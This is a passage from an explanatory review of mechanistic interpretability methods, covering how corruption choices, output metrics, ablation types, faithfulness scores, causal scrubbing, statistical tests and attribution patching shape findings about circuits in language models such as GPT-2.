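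Noise does not always exaggerate. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise, by a factor of up to four. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, replacement detected five heads and noise detected eight, with three in common. On IOI, two of the three output measures flagged head 0.10 as harmful under noise, although it is a duplicate-token head that helps with the task.

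Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training. They checked the name mover heads, which place an average attention weight of 0.58 on the indirect object in clean prompts. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reversed the names' roles but preserved this pattern. Adding noise to the same token left weights of 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names. That alone is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because the noise also hides which name repeats, and divided attention may be the normal result.

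In a second, more persuasive test, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). The name movers' attention also did not return to normal under noise, so the restored signal apparently no longer worked as it does in a clean run.

The higher peak in factual recall may have another cause. Replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, but noise can destroy that information too. A site that helps recover it would therefore matter more under noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable pairs exist, but they don't call the noise results illusory.

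They also questioned the practice of restoring several layers at once. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP blocks gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The blocks may work together, or restoring them jointly may keep corrupted information out of the window. In either case, the effect comes from restoring the whole window, so it doesn't show that the layer at the centre is special.

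### How the output measure can create or hide a site

Causal tracing measures the probability of the right answer, while the IOI studies mostly use the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda compared the two metrics for MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, restoring five layers at a time. The table gives the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
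|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token stands out when effects are measured by probability. When they are measured by logit difference, it matters only slightly more than the middle tokens under replacement, and less than they do under noise. Part of the evidence for this site therefore depends on which measure is used.

Probability is a curved function of the logits. If a model chooses between two answers, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its logit minus the other answer's. Suppose a component always adds 2 to d. Moving d from −6 to −4, or from 4 to 6, raises the probability by only 1.6 percentage points, but moving it from −1 to 1 raises it by 46 points. Measured by probability, the component therefore looks important only when the other components have brought d close to 0.

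Accuracy changes even more abruptly. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −2.5 and each of five components adds 1 when restored. Restoring any one of them leaves the answer wrong, so accuracy doesn't identify any of them. If the researcher restores them cumulatively, accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at the third, which looks like the place where the model computes the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show a similar effect in GPT-2 medium, where the rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, although the logit difference rises more gradually.

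Measuring probability can also hide components that hurt the task, because probability cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Restoring negative name mover 11.10 lowered this by 0.022, just short of the threshold for detection. When they used three unrelated names instead, this probability started at 0.0005, and they detected neither negative name mover. Using the logit difference, they detected both in both cases.

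Damage to the model can also raise the logit difference. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that only makes the output more uniform looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and relying most on the logit difference when the measures conflict.

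### What an ablation puts in the gap

Ablation raises the same problem in another form, because the researcher has to put something in place of the activation.

| Ablation | Information removed | Artificial state | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component adds, including what it adds on every prompt | The residual stream lacks a term that later layers normally receive | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
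| Mean | Only the variation between prompts | An average that may match no real output | Does the output need to vary with the prompt? |
| Resample (value from a random prompt) | What the component carries about this prompt | A real output that may conflict with the rest of the model | What happens if the component processes the wrong prompt? |
| Optimal (the least harmful constant) | What the component carries about this prompt | A trained vector that may match no real output | How well can the model do without prompt-specific information from this component? |

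Suppose a component outputs 10.1 on half of the prompts and 9.9 on the other half. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, a change of about 10 that could disrupt every later layer. Mean ablation sets the output to 10 and removes only the 0.1 deviation that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

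Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can disrupt the model. *Deletion* removes information the model needed, while *spoofing* inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives contradictory signals. A researcher who wants to know whether a component's information matters is interested only in deletion.

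To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with a constant a*, chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = argmin_a E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the model's output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component set to a, L measures the difference between the two, and E averages over the task's prompts. The best constant, a*, gives the lowest average loss of any constant. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so their average loss can't be lower. Resample ablation can't do better either if it draws the replacement independently of the prompt, because its average loss is then an average of the losses from fixed values. In practice, gradient descent only approximates a*.

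Li and Janson applied each method to the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI. They also compared the methods with counterfactual patching, which uses the same sentence with random names.

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
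| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. Both remove all of the component's information about the prompt, so the extra damage must come from the replacement value. The correlations are less conclusive because counterfactual patching is itself just another method and may not reveal the true mechanism.

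Optimal ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. It replaces the component's output with a constant fitted to the task, which preserves anything the component does identically on every prompt. For example, if a head always raised the scores of names in general, the constant could do the same. A small loss shows that the model doesn't need prompt-specific information from the component, but the component may still do something necessary.

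Li and Janson then repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the noisy subject embeddings. For attention at the last token, the best window of five layers (30 to 34) recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, down from 7.0% under noise. The new map is sharper, and attention layers 30, 32 and 34 stand out individually, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knew the true sites.

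Some conclusions hold across different replacement values. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with zero, mean, resampled and Gaussian values. Ablating heads individually scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the value, whereas ablating them with the name movers already removed scored between 0.941 and 0.974. The second method scored higher with all four values, so its advantage does not depend on using zero ablation.

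*Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked highest for factual recall under swapping, zero ablation and mean ablation, although the effect sizes differed. Zhang and Nanda note that this block strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task, which makes the agreement between methods less impressive.

### Re-tests on newer models

The causal tracing results above come mainly from GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Later studies have mostly found the early site again, but they agree less about which components matter there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four newer models. Two were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words rather than predict the next one. All four had a site at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, mainly in the MLP blocks. Early attention also contributed, to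 a smaller degree, in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) attribute a much larger role to attention in Qwen models, but their tests conflict. Restoring clean activations in a noised run pointed to early attention, but freezing parts of the model at their corrupted values pointed to the MLP blocks. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, freezing the attention layer where the effect was most concentrated reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. A third test, which set outputs to zero over five layers, again pointed to early attention.

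Choe and colleagues trust the first and third tests, and argue that information can bypass a frozen attention layer. A simpler explanation may be that the subject's earlier tokens are still noisy in a restored run, so attention at the subject's last token reads mostly corrupted states anyway, and freezing it at its corrupted output changes little. If so, early attention could gather the words of the name and the MLP blocks could process the result, and the tests would not conflict. The study also uses noise to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect, so it extends causal tracing to new models without addressing Zhang and Nanda's criticisms.

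*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) shows how precise such a result can be. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer contains several MLP "experts", and a router selects a few for each token. The researchers chose sites using one set of facts and tested them on another. In Mixtral, they chose layer 19, but layer 21 scored slightly higher on the new facts (0.496 against 0.457). They therefore claim to have located a band of middle layers rather than a single layer. One expert in Qwen3 had a specific effect on the new facts, but the expert chosen in Mixtral did not.

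In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a minimal set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can state a fact about it. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they ran the representation of "Angela Merkel" through only the chosen layers. They used states from the same prompt about Bill Gates as replacement values in the skipped layers. A set of layers passed the test if the model still answered "German".

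In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the sets averaged 5.9 layers, counting the embedding as a layer, and about a third of them skipped at least one layer between their first and last. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different working set for 80% of the facts. These sets ended at layer 13.9 on average.

They then changed only what went into the skipped layers, replacing the Bill Gates states with the latest state of "Angela Merkel". The alternative sets stayed about the same length (9.0 layers instead of 9.5) but ended at layer 17.7. Qwen3 8B showed a similar shift, from 18.1 to 20.9. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting states force the model to compute the answer earlier. The number of layers seems fairly stable, but their depth depends partly on the experimenter's choice of replacement. It is unclear whether the model uses the alternative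 layers when nobody intervenes. The test also has the threshold problem of any discrete measure, because it checks whether the top answer stays right.

### What noising and denoising establish

Heimersheim and Nanda test sufficiency by denoising and necessity by noising. If denoising a set of components restores the behaviour, they conclude that the set forms a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that everything relevant upstream passes through it. If noising a component breaks the behaviour, they conclude that the component is part of the circuit.

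Their own toy example shows how much these verdicts depend on the corrupted prompt. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies the first word to the position of the second, and the neuron raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both "Nobel" and "Peace". Heimersheim and Nanda work through the case of two random words and suggest the other two corruptions. The verdicts on the head follow from the circuit:

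| Corrupted prompt | Does denoising the head restore "Prize"? | Does noising the head break "Prize"? |
|---|---|---|
| Two random words | No | Yes |
| A random word, then "Peace" | Yes | Yes |
| "Nobel", then a random word | No | No |

The head's function stays the same, but the effect of patching it depends on which words are corrupted. When both words are replaced with random ones, restoring "Nobel" is not enough to recover the behaviour, because "Peace" is missing too. When only the first word is corrupted, restoring "Nobel" is enough. When only the second is corrupted, patching the head changes nothing, because it already carries "Nobel" in both runs. A component is therefore necessary or sufficient only relative to a particular contrast between prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda accept this and advise researchers to try several corruptions.

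It is fair to require a component to pass under every corruption when the corruptions all change the same variable, for instance when a researcher replaces the Eiffel Tower with many different landmarks. If they change different variables, a component need not pass under all of them, and disagreement helps to show what each component responds to. In Zhang and Nanda's two IOI experiments, this requirement would keep only three of the nine heads and discard every S-inhibition head.

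For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ in one small respect. Such prompts also make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. To confirm a proposed circuit, the researcher should instead use prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, noise all the components outside it, and check that the behaviour remains.

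## Tests of a whole circuit

A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside it. With the logit difference as the output measure, a common normalised version is

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Here "clean" and "corrupted" are the full model's logit differences on the two inputs. "Circuit" is the logit difference on the clean input when every component outside the circuit has its corrupted activation. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and a score of 1 (100%) means it matches the full model.

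### Scores above 100%

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.5, the corrupted one is 0.5, and the circuit alone reaches 4.1. The score is (4.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 1.2, or 120%. A score above 100% can occur when the full model contains heads that lower the logit difference. If some heads raise it by 3.6 and others lower it by 0.6, the full model reaches 0.5 + 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.5, and a circuit with only the helpful heads reaches 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1. In the IOI task, the negative name movers are heads that lower the logit difference.

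A circuit that scores 120% therefore leaves out something the model does, so it isn't a better account of the model than one that scores 100%. A circuit can also score exactly 100% with parts missing, because omitting both harmful heads worth 0.6 and helpful heads worth 0.6 would leave the score unchanged.

Wang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by reporting a gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. Because the gap is an absolute value, an overshoot counts as an error. To measure F(C), they replaced each head outside the circuit with its average activation over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so researchers often describe the IOI circuit as 87% faithful. They calculate this percentage without subtracting a corrupted baseline.

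A naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, was also tested. The gap between its performance and the model's was only 0.1, smaller than the gap for the full 26-head circuit. Faithfulness alone would therefore give no reason to include the other 13 heads.

### Completeness and minimality

Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the whole task. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues' *completeness* test looks for such omissions by damaging the circuit and the full model in the same way:

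1. Choose a set K of heads from the circuit.
2. Ablate K in the full model and record the average logit difference, F(M \ K).
3. Ablate K along with everything outside the circuit, and record F(C \ K).
4. Take the absolute difference between the two, the *incompleteness score*, and repeat for other choices of K.

In the imaginary model, ablating the known circuit removes everything in the proposed account, but the full model still does the task using the other circuit. The incompleteness score is therefore large.

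A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues chose sets at random, removed whole groups such as the name movers, and ran a greedy search that built up K to make the score as large as possible. The random sets and the groups gave small scores for the 26-head circuit and clearly larger ones for the naive circuit, so the additional heads improve the account. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full logit difference, and similarly bad sets for the naive circuit. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the sets had in common.

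*Minimality* concerns the opposite mistake, including heads that do nothing. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K such that removing v still matters after K is gone:

minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

Before testing each head, the researchers removed a set K of other heads from the circuit, so that redundant heads would also show an effect. Removing any head in the IOI circuit then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value of 3.56. That is a low bar, since it amounts to less than 0.04 and the researchers could choose a different K for each head. The backup name movers had the smallest effects.

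A toy study, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, also found it useful to test what lies outside the circuit. It treats a candidate circuit as a single component and applies noising and denoising to both the circuit and its surroundings. Several candidates tied with perfect scores when the circuit itself was patched. Only patching the surroundings singled out one set of nodes, and even that could not distinguish different sets of connections between the same nodes.

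### Six choices behind one percentage

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues performed the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define a circuit ablation:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP blocks, the separate inputs to each head, or single neurons |
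| Type of part | *Nodes* (a component's output, wherever it goes), *edges* (its output as one later component receives it) or *branches* (whole paths from input to output) |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit does not specify |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

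They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then re-tested the IOI circuit, varying some of these choices and some details of the calculation.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Rises substantially |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Falls (statistically clear for nodes but not for edges) |
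| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Falls |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Rises |
| Test only sentences that begin with the subject's name | Rises |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing the two averages | Rises substantially |

Depending on the combination, the score moved from 87% to above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues described particular connections at particular positions, so the combination of edges and specific token positions matches their claim most closely. Its median score was well above 100%.

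Invented numbers can illustrate the last row of the table. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. The second prompt, on which the full model barely prefers one name to the other, dominates that average.

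Real scores also vary greatly between prompts. On the IOI task, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model's average much better than it matches the model on individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with other circuits. In one task, the language model Pythia 2.8B has to name an athlete's sport from three options. When they replaced all the model's activations with mean values, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resampled activations, both the fully ablated model and the proposed circuit scored 0%, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The researchers who proposed the circuit wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not everything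 the task needs, so the 0% score doesn't refute them.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out under resampling, which preserves it. Both circuits are valid because the two ablations test different things.

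This is a fair defence of variation between replacement values. It doesn't cover the number of prompts in the mean or the order of averaging, because neither is part of a claim about a circuit. A percentage score that depends on those details is less informative than it looks.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter, but a circuit could pass this test even if the role of every part were described wrongly. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method that also tests those descriptions.

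Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to say whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher believes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second and D combines the results, while component C and the third number play no part. Causal scrubbing then works as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph, with a node for each variable ("is the first number greater than 3?"), and match each node to a component.
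2. Pick a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
3. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component in the hypothesis, use a different random input that has the same value of the variable. The activation of A can come from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
4. For everything that should not matter, use the value from any random input.
5. Run the network with all these replacements at once, repeat for many reference inputs, and average the loss (the measure of the network's error).

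If the hypothesis is right, none of the replacements should matter. The score is

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L_model is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs.

Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no closing bracket comes too early. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also explained how the first two heads work, 84% when it explained the third head instead, and 72% when it explained both. Testing the combined hypothesis used up to 51 different inputs in one run. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements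 and so has more chances to fail, so a vague hypothesis can score higher without being closer to the truth.

The method also showed that a well-known account of *induction* was incomplete. In that account, a model continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. This recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. A revised account, which allowed the heads to match three tokens instead of one and to use several more routes for information, recovered 86%.

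### False hypotheses that pass

A high score does not prove a hypothesis, because errors can cancel. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example in which a model has to add up four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing therefore resamples that number:

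| What happens to the last number | How often | Error |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the error on each input would reveal the problem, since half of the errors have changed. This kind of cancellation is more likely when a model does the task badly, because a false hypothesis can then improve some answers while making others worse.

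Some failures remain even if the researcher checks every input. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. It also can't show how a component computes its output if the hypothesis treats the whole computation as one node. For example, the hypothesis that one part of a network sorts a list will get the same score whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. Redwood Research also warns that leaving out inhibitory heads, such as the negative name movers, can inflate the score, just as it inflates faithfulness.

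Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the team to abandon the field. He suspected that others avoided it partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of toy models that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well, so the poor scores elsewhere don't seem to be due to the test being impossible to pass.

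### Which circuits pass statistical tests

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. They began with three strict ones:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
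- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random.

They tried these tests on six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a program that compiles known algorithms into transformers. Another performs the docstring task, in which a model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

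| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, in a four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Conflicting reports |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges stood out from the random ones. The Tracr circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, because they give exactly the same output as the full model.

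The IOI circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three trained circuits did so on 3 to 10%. This test counts how often a circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the independence test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes when the data show no clear relationship, which can happen because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real relationship.

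Shi and colleagues' more lenient tests compare each circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing a random set of edges of the same size from the rest of the model. But the researchers could delete about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, with little change in faithfulness.

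As with the knockout of all 144 heads described earlier, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the IOI circuit. This happened when the test replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but not when it set them to zero.

### Error guarantees when researchers choose tests as they go

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Interpretability researchers often check the results after a few hundred prompts and stop once the score looks convincing, or search for prompts on which the circuit fails. Stopping this way makes a good score more likely to arise by chance, and searching for failures makes the average score unrepresentative.

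Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the first problem by using a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with a probability of at least 95%. The researcher can then stop at any time. In the simplest version, the interval after n tests extends by

b_n = √(log(2/δ_n) / 2n), with δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²),

on either side of the measured average, for scores between 0 and 1. Here δ is the total permitted risk of error, 0.05 for 95% confidence, and δ_n is the part of it allotted to the nth interval. The δ_n add up to δ. After 2,000 tests, the margin is about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for a similar interval that permits only one look. A more elaborate version, which exploits the low variance of the scores, cut the margin to about 0.005 in Asiaee's IOI experiments.

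To address the second problem, Asiaee weights the results. If the researcher tests one kind of intervention twice as often as planned, each result of that kind counts half as much. The search can then concentrate on likely failures without changing the average being estimated. The researcher still draws some tests from the original plan to keep the weights from becoming too large. A researcher who tries many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction, such as dividing the permitted risk by the number of circuits.

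On the IOI task, Asiaee restored circuits of 3 to 13 heads in corrupted runs and measured how much of the clean logit difference returned. The 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% on average, and certifying that the true average was at least 90% took 102 tests. But the circuit with only the three name movers recovered 96.4% and needed 110 tests. This is unsurprising because name movers are late heads, which already carry the results of earlier computation. The score is also capped at 100%, so it does not show when a circuit outperforms the model.

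The guarantee covers only the chosen average. To test a simplified version of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee swapped some of its internal values and made the same swaps in the original. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures can be statistically sound, but a researcher still has to decide which kind of intervention the claim is about.

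### Scoring circuits of many sizes

Most automatic methods give every edge an importance score, and the researcher decides how many edges to keep, so one method can produce circuits of many sizes. A method could look good at one size and bad at another, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, combines results from many sizes. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe its two measures. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) measures how well the circuits do the task, so higher is better. The *circuit-model difference* (CMD) measures how much the circuits' behaviour differs from the full model's, so lower is better.

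Suppose a method's circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.6, 1.4 and 1.0 at three sizes. In a simplified version with equal weights, the CPR is the average score, 1.0, which looks like perfect agreement with the model. The CMD is the average distance from 1, about 0.27, because two of the circuits don't match the model.

Mondorf and colleagues entered a method that averages the edge scores from four others. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.89 for the standard baseline. Its CMD was 0.03, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.02, so the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders on this task. Circuits that perform on average more than twice as well as the model can't also match it as closely as a CMD of 0.03 implies, so the two scores must come from different circuits. This is presumably because a method can drop harmful edges to raise its CPR and keep them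 to lower its CMD.

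## Whether different methods find the same components

Patching every component of a large model is slow, so researchers mostly estimate the effects with faster methods. Each method produces its own list of important components. The lists should overlap if they reflect how the model works rather than how each method works. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

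A score means little without knowing how much overlap chance would produce. If two methods each pick a fraction p of the components at random, they will on average share a fraction p² and together cover 2p − p², so the expected index is roughly

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

Two lists chosen at random have an expected Jaccard overlap of about 0.005 if each contains 1% of the components, 0.05 if each contains 10%, and 0.18 if each contains 30%. A score of 0.2 is therefore far above chance for small circuits but barely above it for large ones. Lists of different lengths can't score 1, even if one contains the other. A list of 10 components that lies inside a list of 30 scores only 0.33.

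### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. It runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, and then makes one backward pass to compute the *gradient*, which is how fast the output measure changes as each activation changes. For each component,

estimated change = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · gradient at a_clean,

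where a is the component's activation. The estimate extends the slope at the clean activation all the way to the corrupted one, so it is exact only if the output responds in a straight line.

Suppose the output rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. The clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0. Actually patching in the corrupted activation lowers the output by 1, but attribution patching estimates no effect because the slope at 3 is zero.

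Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. At activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, which is much closer to −1.

EAP-IG gets these intermediate points by blending the embeddings of the two prompts and running the whole model on each blend. This changes every other component too, whereas a real patch leaves the rest of the input as it was. Using more steps makes the average more precise but doesn't turn it into a noising or denoising effect. EAP-IG can differ from both when a component has a large interaction effect.

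A third method, *relevance patching* (RelP), uses a modified gradient. During the backward pass, it treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the normalisation scale.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They write the true effect of changing an activation by δ as

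true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One more backward pass gives the second, which can then be added as a correction.

The error comes mainly from how the later layers respond, not from the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

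The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The version of integrated gradients used here changes only the patched component's activation, unlike the version in EAP-IG.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
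| IOI, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| IOI, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Factual recall, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

On IOI, the five-step correction removes most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation is so large that a single correction overshoots. The factual results are harder to explain. With enough steps, the last two methods should both converge on the exact effect of the patch, but they stall at almost the same large error. This suggests that something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measured effects.

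A method can misestimate the size of effects and still find mostly the same components. Attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that real patching ranked highest on IOI in GPT-2. But it underestimated the effect of head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, by a factor of 4.4, and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. The score for head 4.11 was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The score is therefore useful for choosing which components to check, but not for deciding which estimates are wrong.

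### Two methods on six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with relevance patching on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers listed the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit was the set of components on at least half of these lists.

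The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If all the circuits were the same size, the two methods' circuits for the same task would share about 37% of their components, and EAP-IG's circuits for the two tasks would share about 72%. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

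Much of this arises because the methods tend to select different kinds of component. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads. Its EAP-IG circuit for IOI contained 21 MLP blocks and 1 head, whereas its RelP circuit contained 4 MLP blocks and 17 heads. These two circuits could share at most five components, so their index could not exceed 5/38, or about 0.13.

The same preference inflates the overlap between tasks. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 must share at least 20, so their index is at least 0.77 even if the tasks are unrelated. The random-set formula would give a baseline of 0.05 here, which is far too low.

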